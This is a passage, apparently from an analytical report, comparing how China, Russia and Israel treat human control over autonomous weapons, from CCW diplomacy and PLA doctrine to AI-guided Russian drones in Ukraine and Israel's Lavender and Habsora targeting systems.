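The critics seem to be right about the ban itself, because China would give up almost nothing that the PLA could plausibly want to use. The fourth characteristic describes a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, which existing law forbids. Few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that might develop unexpected abilities, because it would endanger their own troops. A ban on weapons that nobody wants can still be useful, especially before anyone has invested in them, and self-learning weapons may become more practical.

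Two of the terms are also vague, which China concedes by encouraging "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution". For example, the definition does not specify whose expectations count. If a drone learns during combat to recognise camouflaged vehicles, its designers may have expected this while its operators did not.

One argument for the Chinese approach is that its conditions for acceptable weapons could be demanding. A rule that people must be able to suspend every such weapon at any time would be stricter in this respect than the American directive, which allows a weapon to finish its attack without supervision within a set time and area. However, China wants each country to choose its own measures and means of implementation "based on their own national situation". It suggests that countries exchange practices and case studies, but proposes no common standard that others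 could hold it to.

China has used stricter language in general statements. Its December 2021 position paper on military AI called on all countries to keep their weapon systems under human control. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported that it also proposed an international mechanism to prevent AI from becoming the decision-maker in the use of weapons. According to OpenGov Asia, the paper asked for human supervision at all times and for human-machine interaction over a weapon's whole life cycle. Taken literally, supervision at all times would rule out the munition without a link. But these were appeals to governments, not orders to the PLA. *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, concluded that Beijing wanted to appear a responsible international player.

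Neither the ban nor the split between acceptable and unacceptable systems has much bearing on targeting software. In 2022 China wrote that the talks should focus on "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload". It argued that a reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern, however autonomous it is, because its autonomy is not part of the killing chain. But China's description of that chain begins with observation. If intelligence staff do most of the work of targeting, as Ekelhof found among Western practitioners, an unarmed drone that misidentifies a building can contribute to an unlawful strike.

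### What Chinese officers write about command

PLA authors discuss similar questions under the heading of "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), meaning war in which AI plays a part in everything from intelligence to command and weapons. In the English version of its 2019 defence white paper, quoted by War on the Rocks, the government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The PLA's National Defense University gave the idea much more prominence in the 2020 edition of its book *Science of Military Strategy*. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) calls this a decisive turn in doctrine, because the book treats intelligentized warfare as the dominant form of future conflict and human-machine collaboration as a way to make better decisions than the enemy.

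"Codifying" may be too strong a word for what the *2020 Science of Military Strategy* does. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, the American research institute that published an English translation, describes the book as a "capstone document" on current Chinese strategy. But it is a university's account of strategy, and it does not specify who may approve an attack. The trial guidelines for joint operations issued in November 2020 by the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA, probably come closer to doing so, but the commission has not released the text. The institute also produced its translation with an automated engine and warns readers to expect inconsistencies and errors, so it would be unwise to base any argument about human control on whether the English version uses "control" or "supervise".

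NIDS (2022), the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, summarised how PLA theorists expect people and machines to share the work of war. AI and human officers would make decisions together, each making up for the other's weaknesses. Uncrewed systems would do most of the fighting at the front, and people would move to the rear to determine strategy and command campaigns. Humans clearly remain in charge of the war in this account, but it is much less clear that any of them would look at individual targets.

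Articles in PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, are more recent and more detailed. The paper's editors print what is politically acceptable, but a signed article on military theory represents only its authors' views. The English translations are unofficial. In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, an article of 24 November on how AI changes military thinking, Zhang and Meng (2026) propose that the human brain should judge quality and the machine should handle quantity. They write that algorithms connect data from many sources within seconds or milliseconds and build a picture of the battlefield that no person could assemble alone, so commanders can concentrate on strategy, weighing values and creative thinking.

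In practice, the machine's share of the work would involve a good deal of judgment. Zhang and Meng describe software that assesses how reliable and timely each piece of information is, discards what it classifies as noise, and gives the commander a cleaned and ranked product instead of raw data. It also lists possible plans with their estimated odds and costs. The commander looks for a satisfactory plan in the time available, because the best one keeps changing as the battle develops. The software could filter out a report that a convoy includes ambulances, and the commander would then decide without knowing that anything was missing.

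Zhang and Meng also want soldiers, drones, reconnaissance platforms and command centres to act as a network of "cognitive nodes". Each node would observe and assess threats without waiting for instructions, so that if an attack disabled a command post, the others could maintain the basic cycle of perception and judgment. This passage concerns understanding the battlefield, and Zhang and Meng do not write that a drone may open fire when it loses contact with its headquarters. But an army that designs its forces to keep functioning without a command post will have to decide what they may attack while the post is disabled.

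Other articles in the newspaper place more weight on people. PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), a 3 December article on the skills commanders need in response to algorithms, insists that human wisdom is irreplaceable in decisions about war. It credits machines with speed, pattern recognition and processing large amounts of information, and people with understanding complex situations, making value judgments and bearing final responsibility. This is the closest these articles come to the language of human control used in Geneva, but it does not specify when the responsible person has to decide.

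Distrust of opaque systems also appears in PLA Daily. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), on uncertainty in AI-assisted command, acknowledges that AI makes the battlefield more transparent but warns that uncertainty has moved into every link of the chain of command, in less visible forms. This could happen with the algorithms Zhang and Meng praise, which find correlations people cannot detect. A commander cannot check such a correlation by thinking it through, so a recommendation based on faulty data or a faulty ranking would look like any other when it reached headquarters.

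A commander who distrusts the software can ask for more time to verify its output, but the expected speed of future war makes such delay harder. PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), an October article on the development of military AI, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that technical advances almost forcibly change how armies fight, often against their commanders' will. The newspaper thus tells officers that their judgment is irreplaceable, but also that technology may change their methods against their will.

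### Whether Party control favours humans or machines

The PLA is the army of the Chinese Communist Party. Political commissars share authority with commanders, and Party committees inside units make the major decisions. One argument is that this gives China a reason to keep humans in command regardless of its views on humanitarian law. The Party controls officers by promoting, disciplining or arresting them, which it cannot do to an algorithm. A weapon that developed unexpected abilities might start a clash near Taiwan that the leadership had not chosen. The Party also has reason to doubt its own equipment, because in June 2024 it expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister who had earlier run weapons procurement, for corruption. On this view, China sincerely wants to ban weapons with the five characteristics because they would threaten the Party's control as well as civilians.

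The opposite argument starts from the Party's distrust of its officers. For about a decade, Chinese military media have criticised some commanders for "five incapables", which include being unable to judge a situation or make operational decisions. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. Leaders who doubt their subordinates' competence and loyalty might prefer software that carries out orders exactly and sends its data directly to them.

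The PLA's intellectual habits could have a similar effect. A 2017 essay in The Strategy Bridge, *数字化*, suggested that Chinese thinking about military AI might diverge from American thinking because the PLA has traditionally approached war through "military science", which strongly emphasizes simulation and war-gaming. Officers who learned to treat command as partly a matter of calculation may find it easier to accept an answer from a machine.

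These arguments concern different people, so they conflict less than they appear to. The Party needs to control whether a war starts, whom China fights and how far the fighting escalates, but it does not need a lieutenant to check every target. The leadership might even gain control if software following rules set in Beijing replaced the lieutenant's judgment. Party control is therefore a good reason to expect human decisions at the top and a working means of stopping weapons, but not to expect that a person will approve each target.

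Even the expectation of a working stop command is uncertain. The network that Zhang and Meng describe is valuable because it keeps working when a command post is lost, but that is also when the Party would find the network hardest to halt. The PLA's rules for uncrewed weapons that lose contact would be the best evidence, but no such rules are known to be public.

### Statements and displays in 2025 and 2026

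China's recent official statements on military AI have been general. In November 2025, China (2025) told the other members of the CCW that military AI should contribute to peace, comply with international humanitarian law and "strive to minimize collateral casualties". A government white paper on arms control from the same month also treats military AI as a matter for international governance. These principles do not specify what a person has to do before an attack, and neither do China's understandings with American presidents, which mainly concern nuclear weapons.

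Defence Minister Dong Jun addressed delegates from nearly 100 countries and regions at the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, in September 2026 (CNA, *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow*, 2026). He urged states to tighten their control over AI (Vedomosti, *Министр обороны Китая призвал страны усилить контроль над ИИ*, 2026). The day before the speech, Xie (2026), of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, warned in the PLA Daily article *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgments and that runaway autonomous systems could escalate a conflict.

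Xie also said that participants at earlier forums had reached a basic consensus that technology must always remain under human control and within effective international rules. The warning about escalation fits the view that the Party fears losing control of its own weapons. But the article was written for an international conference where China wanted to appear responsible, so it is weak evidence of how the PLA designs its weapons.

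China displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines at a military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025. For the Zhuhai Airshow, due to open on 7 December 2026, the PLA planned an unusually large display to impress audiences at home, foreign governments and potential buyers, according to Defense News' *The PLA super-sizes its weapons displays it at China’s biennial air show* (2026). Zhao (2026), in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, reports that a state manufacturer would bring full-scale versions of two advanced combat drones, the CH-7 and the CH-9. Visitors cannot see from such displays whether a drone's software requires human approval before an attack. The human role in exported drones will also depend partly on the buyer, because China leaves the regulation of acceptable weapons to each state.

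One exhibit, Hongshan, bears more directly on human control. Made by a subsidiary of the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, it is software that coordinates drones, ground vehicles and boats from different manufacturers. It first appeared in 2024 with demonstrations of swarm flights. *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, describes a new version that combines intelligence, simulates the battlefield, generates strike plans with AI and assesses the results. At the show, staff in Zhuhai were to send commands to a base in Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 kilometres away.

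The company advertises "effective control and traceability", and the commands from Zhuhai suggest that people can direct the system remotely. But uncrewed vehicles are also meant to form groups by themselves and adjust to changing conditions, and the software refines its tactics with data from "operational confrontations". This resembles the learning in China's fifth characteristic, though nothing in the report suggests that the system exceeds its designers' expectations. Even if it did, a Hongshan swarm that people could stop would fall outside the ban.

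Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told the Global Times that autonomous decision-making at the remote end is essential to compensate for satellite delays. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite takes about a quarter of a second to arrive, which is a long time for a drone avoiding a collision. The delay is a good reason to let drones steer and coordinate themselves, but not to let them choose what to attack, because a quarter of a second adds little when a person needs thirty seconds to study a target. Jamming would be a more serious problem, since an abort command only works if it reaches the drone.

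## Russia: human control as a matter for each state

Russia agrees that people should control autonomous weapons, but it wants each state to decide what that control means. Like China, it explains its position mainly in papers for other governments. Its working paper for the 2024 Geneva talks, CCW/GGE.1/2024/WP.2, appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024). Russia also sent the UN Secretary-General a submission that year that sets out its argument step by step.

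### From existing law to national discretion

Russia holds that IHL already applies fully to autonomous weapons and that faithful compliance can address the concerns about them, a position it also took in *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). It therefore opposes new bans and restrictions for now, and considers even talks on "rules of behaviour" premature. It also wants the subject to stay in the CCW, where the consensus rule gives it a veto. In November 2024 it voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons for the second year running, as the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) records.

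Russia accepts human control as an important constraint. It says the weapon's control system should allow "a human operator or the upper-level control system" to change how the weapon operates or switch it off. Russia doesn't define "upper-level control system", so the term could mean a headquarters or another computer.

Russia stands apart in claiming that each state should choose its own "forms and methods of human control" and can ensure control "by means other than direct control". It lists eight means: limiting the types of target; limiting the duration, area and scale of the weapon's operation; making the weapon more reliable; testing it in real conditions; letting only trained people manage it; supervising production; supervising the sorting and disposal of components; and timely intervention and deactivation. Only the last requires anyone to act after launch.

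The official who assigns the weapon its mission and orders its use is responsible. This person must understand how the weapon works, decide whether to use it, and plan its use. Neither the American directive nor the Chinese papers identify one responsible person as clearly.

Russia rejects "meaningful human control" because it thinks such categories have no general relation to law and only politicise the talks. In 2025 it extended its whole position from autonomous weapons to all weapons and military equipment with AI. It also added to the terms it rejects, which now include "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability". Yet greater reliability comes first among Russia's own means of control. Russia seems to accept reliability as an engineering aim but not as a standard that foreigners could apply.

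The 2025 submission also mentions a concept, adopted in 2022, for how the armed forces develop and use weapons with AI. This is the nearest Russian counterpart to the Pentagon's directive, and as a military document it should matter more to officers than a diplomatic paper. But Russia gave the UN only the title and the year, as part of its evidence that its forces follow IHL. The submission therefore doesn't show whether the concept requires officers to do any of the things the diplomats describe.

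### What the definition leaves out

Russia defines a lethal autonomous weapons system as "a fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that is meant to carry out "combat and support missions without any involvement of the operator".

The words "other than ordnance" exclude mines and homing missiles. They probably also exclude loitering munitions and other drones that destroy themselves in the attack, because the drone itself is the munition. "Without any involvement" excludes a ship's gun that fires by itself while the crew supervises, and perhaps any weapon for which an operator has programmed a route. That leaves reusable uncrewed vehicles and aircraft that fight entirely by themselves. The definition doesn't mention killing or choosing targets, so a robot that carried supplies to the front without an operator seems to fit it.

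Russia adds that states should not put "existing highly automated military systems" into a special category for immediate bans, arguing that automation makes those systems accurate. Russia has many such systems to protect from a ban. In 1983 the Soviet Union introduced the Granit anti-ship missile, which had early AI algorithms in its on-board computer. It also built Perimeter, a system for nuclear retaliation.

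The Russian Federation (2018) complained that the Geneva talks were speculative, partly because no lethal autonomous weapons were in operation. Under the Russian definition, that could remain the case for a long time, no matter how many attack drones choose their own targets.

### Officials and scholars on autonomy

Officials in Moscow speak more enthusiastically about autonomy than Russia's diplomats do. At a forum in August 2022, the Defence Ministry announced a department for AI in weapons, according to C4ISRNET's *Russia military to develop weapons using artificial intelligence* (2022). TASS, the state news agency, quoted an official named Yelistratov as saying at the forum that "a war of the future is a war of machines" and that more intelligent weapons would mean fewer losses, apparently among Russian soldiers. Yelistratov added that in the present "transition period" the ministry was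 still paying much attention to training people.

That December President Putin called for more AI "at all levels of decision-making" in the army and said that recent experience had shown the advantage of weapons that work quickly and almost automatically (TASS, *Artificial intelligence to be used in army decision-making*, 2022). By June 2026 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov was praising the army's new AI-powered drone units (state outlet Sputnik, *West Lags Behind Russia’s Next-Gen Model of Drone Warfare*, 2026). These remarks are good evidence that the leadership wants faster and more automatic weapons, but they contain no rule about who must approve an attack.

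Russian scholars are more worried. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, wrote for the Russian International Affairs Council that military autonomy and machine learning create new threats and that it is crucial to identify them in time. This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's view that nothing needs to change. Military theorists have other concerns. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), a collection by the American research organisation CNA, includes an article arguing that planning from forecasts and prepared scenarios is no longer enough when the boundary between peace and war is blurred.

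Foreign analysts find that Russia has high ambitions for military AI but limited means. A study by Anna Nadibaidze for the American think tank FPRI (2022) lists AI, robotics and autonomy, in weapons and in decision-making, among the priorities for modernising the Russian forces. The title of Zysk's *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (2023) refers to the gap between ambitions and means. In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Dubow (2026) argues that Russia lags in large general models, partly because the invasion of Ukraine drove technical talent abroad, but has become a leader in narrow military uses of machine learning. A drone can recognise fuel tanks, for example, without a large general model.

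### Which drones choose their own targets

Until recently the operator chose the target and the drone only followed it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, describes "machine vision" drones that store the image of a target and stay locked on to it as it moves. The drones could not tell targets apart by themselves. Even the lock was unreliable. Footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, lock on to an armoured vehicle and then swerve at the last moment into a pile of debris.

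The V2U, a Russian attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence described in mid-2025, may have gone further. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), the Ukrainians reported that it can search for and select targets by itself, and it reportedly flies in groups of two to about six. They had recovered its computer, a Jetson Orin module from the American company Nvidia. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that the same camera and computer can also be used to navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. The hardware therefore shows that the drone could run targeting software, but doesn't prove that it did.

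The evidence is much better for an AI-guided version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone. On 3 July 2026, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported large numbers of them over the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Three days later, one exploded near a petrol station there and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026) investigated the strike for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the findings.

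The drones that Ukrainian investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Its Jetson module was unencrypted, so the investigators could see the terrain images it used to stay on course and code that showed which kinds of object it was trained to attack. In their reconstruction, an operator sent the drone to the petrol station and the software was meant to pick the final target, probably a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

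Nearly all of this comes from one side in the war. The reporters photographed modules inside two other drones from the attack, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed people. Still, a missing antenna, radio silence and readable target code together make a stronger case than a recovered chip. Kateryna Bondar of the American think tank CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

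If the reconstruction is right, a person made the decision that put civilians in danger by choosing the petrol station as the target, and the software only looked for the best place to hit it. That is a smaller role for the software than some headlines suggest. An American reviewer might even argue that the drone was semi-autonomous, because an operator had selected the target.

Other reports describe a wider search. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky, said that most of the data in downed drones is encrypted but that the readable part includes the names of objects such as tanks, cars and locomotives. The Russian state broadcaster RT repeated these remarks in September 2026. Beskrestnov said that operators need not specify a target and can tell a drone to follow a railway until it finds a train and then hit the locomotive. The list of names apparently also included Nova Poshta,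 a Ukrainian parcel company. He took the growth in the V2U's storage, from 128 gigabytes to as much as 4 terabytes, as a sign of bigger AI models, though terrain images for navigation could also fill it.

A Russian commander with the call sign Balu told RT in August 2026 that his side was hitting Ukrainian soldiers with drones that recognise their uniforms. If this is true, using them poses a serious legal problem, because the law protects wounded or surrendering soldiers, who still wear the uniform.

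The table also includes weaker cases from Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field testing deadly next gen AI drone*, The EurAsian Times' *New Russian Drones “Reshape” Ukraine War; AI-Powered Autonomy Outmaneuvers Kiev’s Defenses*, The Insider and RT.

| Russian weapon | Reported ability | Basis for the report | Does it show that the weapon chooses targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet-3 | Stays locked on to a chosen target | Combat footage | No, the operator chooses |
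| V2U | Searches for and selects targets | Recovered hardware, Ukrainian statements | Suggestive |
| Molniya, AI version | Picks the final target near a programmed place | Recovered hardware, target code, no antenna or radio signals | Yes, if the Ukrainian findings are right |
| Shahed MS001 drone | Identifies targets by itself | A Ukrainian official's statement | Weak evidence |
| S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile | Possible use of AI | Recovered Jetson module | No, only that it could run such software |
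| Artemis-10 drone | Machine vision | Maker's presentation in October 2025 | No |
| Geran drone, "Seeker" version | Possibly machine vision | Experts' reading of ministry information | No |

### How jamming favours autonomy

An ordinary attack drone sends video to its operator and receives commands by radio. Jamming often cuts this link close to the target, because defenders place their jammers there. The Institute for the Study of War attributes Ukraine's interest in machine vision to this problem, since a drone that has locked onto its target can finish the attack after losing the signal.

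But jamming does not force anyone to let the drone choose its target. When early machine-learning drones disappointed, both armies turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which are immune to radio jamming and keep the operator in control to the end. According to *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026), Russia has also put cameras and mesh networks on its long-range drones. In a mesh network, each drone relays signals for the others, so the link can survive the loss of one path. If the target is fixed, or the operator saw it before losing the signal, locking the drone onto it is enough. Software has to choose the target only when nobody could see it in time, as with a train somewhere behind the lines.

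Another incentive would remain even if all jamming stopped. Zakharchenko reports that the new Molniya may escape conventional drone detectors, many of which work by picking up radio signals. A drone without a transmitter emits none. One operator can also launch many such drones without flying each one, and the Jetson modules cost only a few hundred dollars. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that such incentives will completely displace targeting by humans.

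Ukraine faces the same pressure and is responding in much the same way. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes small Ukrainian modules that recognise targets and guide many types of drone through the final approach. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing drones in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Toggweiler's *Ukraine* reported in June 2026 that a Ukrainian unit had killed Russian soldiers with autonomous drones in a test two years earlier. The Molniya strike was therefore not the first time such a weapon killed in this war. Ukraine has a different doctrine but also faces enemy jamming, and it is building drones that choose targets too, so Russian doctrine cannot be the main reason Russian drones do so.

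### Arguments for and against national discretion

Critics tend to treat the Russian position simply as obstruction. In Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 1*, on the March 2024 session, campaigners wrote that a handful of states clearly never intend to allow negotiations on a treaty, and they reported the Russian delegate's frustration with those who want one. They may be right about the motive, but Russia's argument still deserves an answer.

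Russia is right that "meaningful human control" is not a term of existing law and that a live operator is not always the best safeguard. If an operator's video breaks up 300 metres from a trench and he guesses the rest, his weapon could be less well controlled than one that searches for ten minutes over a field where staff have confirmed that there are no civilians. Ekelhof's finding that most targeting work happens long before anyone fires supports this second point. Russia also makes it harder for a commander to blame the software by naming the official who gives the order.

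Russia's claim that autonomous weapons make fewer errors than people is weaker, because Russia calls it "common knowledge" and offers no data. The Lancet drone that hit debris and the Molniya drone that could not get around a building are reasons to ask for that data, though they don't refute the claim, since human pilots also miss.

The main problem with Russia's position is that it gives other states almost nothing to hold Russia to. Any of the eight means can count as control, and Russia sets no minimum for any of them. Taken literally, the position would let a state launch a weapon that nobody can stop and cite good quality control at the factory as human control. States must review new weapons, but Russia stresses that Article 36 doesn't oblige them to publish the results or give anyone information about them.

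Russia does set one testable condition, that an operator or an upper-level system should be able to deactivate the weapon. If the Ukrainian findings are correct, Russia has used a drone that fails this condition because it has no antenna to receive the order. Russia could not easily exempt the drone by calling it ordnance, because in 2025 its diplomats applied the condition to all weapons with AI. They could still reply that each state may choose its own forms of control and that the limits on the drone's route and target type were sufficient control.

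They could also answer, correctly, that the law itself binds Russia. If the petrol station was a civilian object, attacking it was unlawful, regardless of who or what chose the propane tank. But to judge whether the responsible official took proper precautions, an investigator would need the order, the limits set for the drone and its test results, and Russia accepts no duty to show any of these to outsiders.

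## Israel: human approval of targets proposed by software

Israel has published a fairly detailed account of who must approve an air strike, which neither Russia nor China has done. It has said much less about autonomous weapons. Israel has no known public counterpart to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, so outsiders have to infer its policy from diplomatic statements and the military's description of its own procedures.

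At the CCW talks in April 2015, the Israeli delegation said it was safe to assume that human judgment would be part of any process to introduce lethal autonomous weapons, from research and programming to the decision to use them. It added that the weapons would operate as people had designed and programmed them and would not make decisions themselves. Like the American directive, this standard allows people to exercise all their judgment before launch. It is also almost impossible to violate, since people design and program every weapon.

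In its 2024 submission to the UN on autonomous weapons, Israel favoured the CCW because the forum focuses on IHL and brings together military, legal and technical experts. It called for more in-depth discussions there that could lead to "tangible consensual outcomes". Like Russia, Israel would keep a veto over any result there.

### The Harpy and autonomy against objects

Israel accepted autonomous attacks on objects long before the Geneva talks began. In the 1980s, state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks air-defence radars. Its crew programs a search area and launches it from the ground. The Harpy flies there, detects radar signals, compares them with a stored library and dives into a radar that matches. No person picks the individual radar, so the Harpy is an autonomous weapon under both the ICRC's definition and the American one. Israel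 has exported it to several countries, including China.

The Harpy's seeker detects a radar but not the people standing beside it, so whoever launches the weapon must judge the risk to civilians across the whole search area before launch. This is manageable for military radars in open country. The company's later Harop adds a camera and a data link that let an operator choose the target or call off the attack.

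Fighters in Gaza give off no such distinctive signal, and many live among civilians. The Israeli military has used decision-support systems to find them, and its main safeguard is that people approve each target.

### The approval process as the military describes it

The fullest official account is *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, which the Israel Defense Forces, or IDF (2024), published in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026. It covers two tools. Habsora, Hebrew for "the gospel", suggests buildings and other physical objects to investigate. Lavender organises intelligence about people whom the military links to armed groups in Gaza. The process runs as follows:

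1. The software cross-references intelligence that analysts have already gathered, and points the analyst to material that is likely to be relevant.
2. A trained analyst independently examines the basis for the suggestion and decides whether the object or person meets the legal definition of a target.
3. An authorised intelligence officer approves the identification.
4. An operational commander decides whether to strike, after weighing operational, policy, humanitarian and legal considerations. Intelligence officers who identify targets do not make this decision.
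5. Before the attack, the military takes feasible precautions and assesses the expected military advantage and civilian harm for that particular strike.

The first three steps follow a standard operating procedure of the Intelligence Directorate, which binds all the IDF's intelligence officers. On paper, it is stricter than the American directive because it covers targeting software and requires a person to identify every target. The military describes the procedure but does not reproduce it, so outsiders cannot see how many sources an analyst must consult or what happens to an officer who skips a step. The military also says that officers from different professions contribute to the decision and that legal considerations are part of it, but it does not say that a lawyer must approve each strike.

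### What intelligence officers told reporters

The main evidence against this account comes from *+972 Magazine*, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. In November 2023, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* reported descriptions of Habsora from seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. The following April, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reported the accounts of six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. The officers were anonymous, and Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify their accounts.

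The war began after Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and abducting 240. The military said it struck 15,000 targets in Gaza in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. It had struck about 136 a day in the 2021 war. Habsora seems to explain part of the increase. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview that the army used to create about 50 targets a year in Gaza but that in 2021 "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that a person still looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend much time on it.

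Lavender, by contrast, rates people. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal researcher, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, describe how in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their paper on Lavender. The software starts with a few confirmed militants and measures how closely everyone else in Gaza resembles them, using data such as phone locations, messages, payments and family ties. It then gives each person a score from 1 to 100 based on that resemblance. Officers set a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a potential target. This description relies partly on journalists' reports, so it is not fully independent of +972's sources.

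According to Abraham, the army first used Lavender only as an aid. In previous wars, the army would bomb a person's home only after an officer had established, through a long process, that the person was a senior member of Hamas's military wing. After 7 October it decided to treat every member of the wing as this kind of target, regardless of rank, but it did not know who most of the junior members were. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it had identified about 90 percent of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

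Four of the officers said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people at its peak. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each person, to confirm that the target was a man. The army assumed that a woman on the list was probably there by mistake, because the armed wings have no female members. Tracking software called "Where's Daddy?" then alerted officers when a marked person came home. Three of the officers said that, to save more expensive weapons, the air force attacked junior targets only with unguided bombs, which often destroyed the whole house.

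Two officers said the army set a limit in advance on how many civilians a strike on a junior member could kill, which one put at 20 and the other at 15. B. said the limit dropped to five after the first week and then rose again. On several occasions, the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in a strike on a battalion or brigade commander.

| Stage | The IDF's account | The officers' account of junior targets early in the war |
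|---|---|---|
| Software output | Information for an analyst to examine | A score that made a person a target above a threshold |
| Human check | Independent examination of the sources | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the target was male |
| Civilian harm | Assessed separately for each strike | A fixed limit for the whole class of targets |
| Decision to strike | A commander weighs each target | Broad approval in advance, subject to the limit on civilian deaths |

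### How well the evidence supports each account

The military rejects nearly all of this. *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database*, published by The Guardian (2024), describes Lavender as "simply a database" and not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to be attacked. The IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said it assesses civilian harm for each strike and denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

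The denial about prediction is hard to accept, because an Israeli officer had described such a system in public. In 2023 the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University, and Abraham obtained the footage and slides. The officer explained how a system finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranks the results and applies a threshold. He said that the army had used it in 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads, and that people make the final decisions. The IDF's denial covered every AI system of that kind, so the lecture casts doubt on it even if the officer was describing a system other than Lavender.

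The military has also changed how it talks about Habsora. In November 2023 its spokesperson said the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) likewise reported that, by the military's own account, AI was selecting many targets in real time. In its 2024 account, the military said the tools cannot select or generate targets on their own. It may have used "target" to mean a proposal in 2023 and an approved target in 2024. Still, it described Habsora as producing targets when it wanted to advertise the system's speed, and began calling it a research aid after it became controversial.

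The reporting supports some of the officers' claims better than others. Four people gave the figure of 37,000, but only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds, and the two officers who described the limit on civilian deaths gave different numbers. The most specific claims also concern the early part of the war. The military's 2024 account refers to the regulations "in force", so it could be accurate about the rules in June 2024 even if officers followed much looser ones in October 2023. But the IDF does not make that defence, and it has not admitted that analysts were ever allowed to skip their examination.

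Other organisations have drawn on the same reporting and added their own criticism. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that machine learning could in theory help analysts identify targets much more accurately, but reports no sign of a process for correcting the model during operations. According to The Jerusalem Post, the IDF told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm and made the human-led process more accurate. Outsiders cannot test that claim using public data.

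### Whether a 20-second check can be lawful

The IDF accepts that its commanders must take feasible precautions, but the rule of precautions sets no minimum time for checking a target. A brief check can be enough if other people have already checked the target, as they had for the F-16 pilot in Ekelhof's example. If several sources had already established that a man was a fighter, 20 seconds could be a reasonable time for a final look at his file.

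The Israeli scholars Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan describe the tools roughly as a preliminary step before human review. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) presents their argument alongside the press allegations. The legal question therefore depends less on the 20 seconds of review than on what anyone had checked beforehand. According to the officers, nobody had checked anything about the individual junior target except through Lavender.

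If so, the check was badly suited to the errors the army knew about. B. said most of them occurred when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. Listening for a male voice could reveal that a woman was now using the phone, but it would miss all of these cases. Lavender also sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and men who shared a militant's name and nickname. The check could not catch those errors either, because nearly all of these people would have been men.

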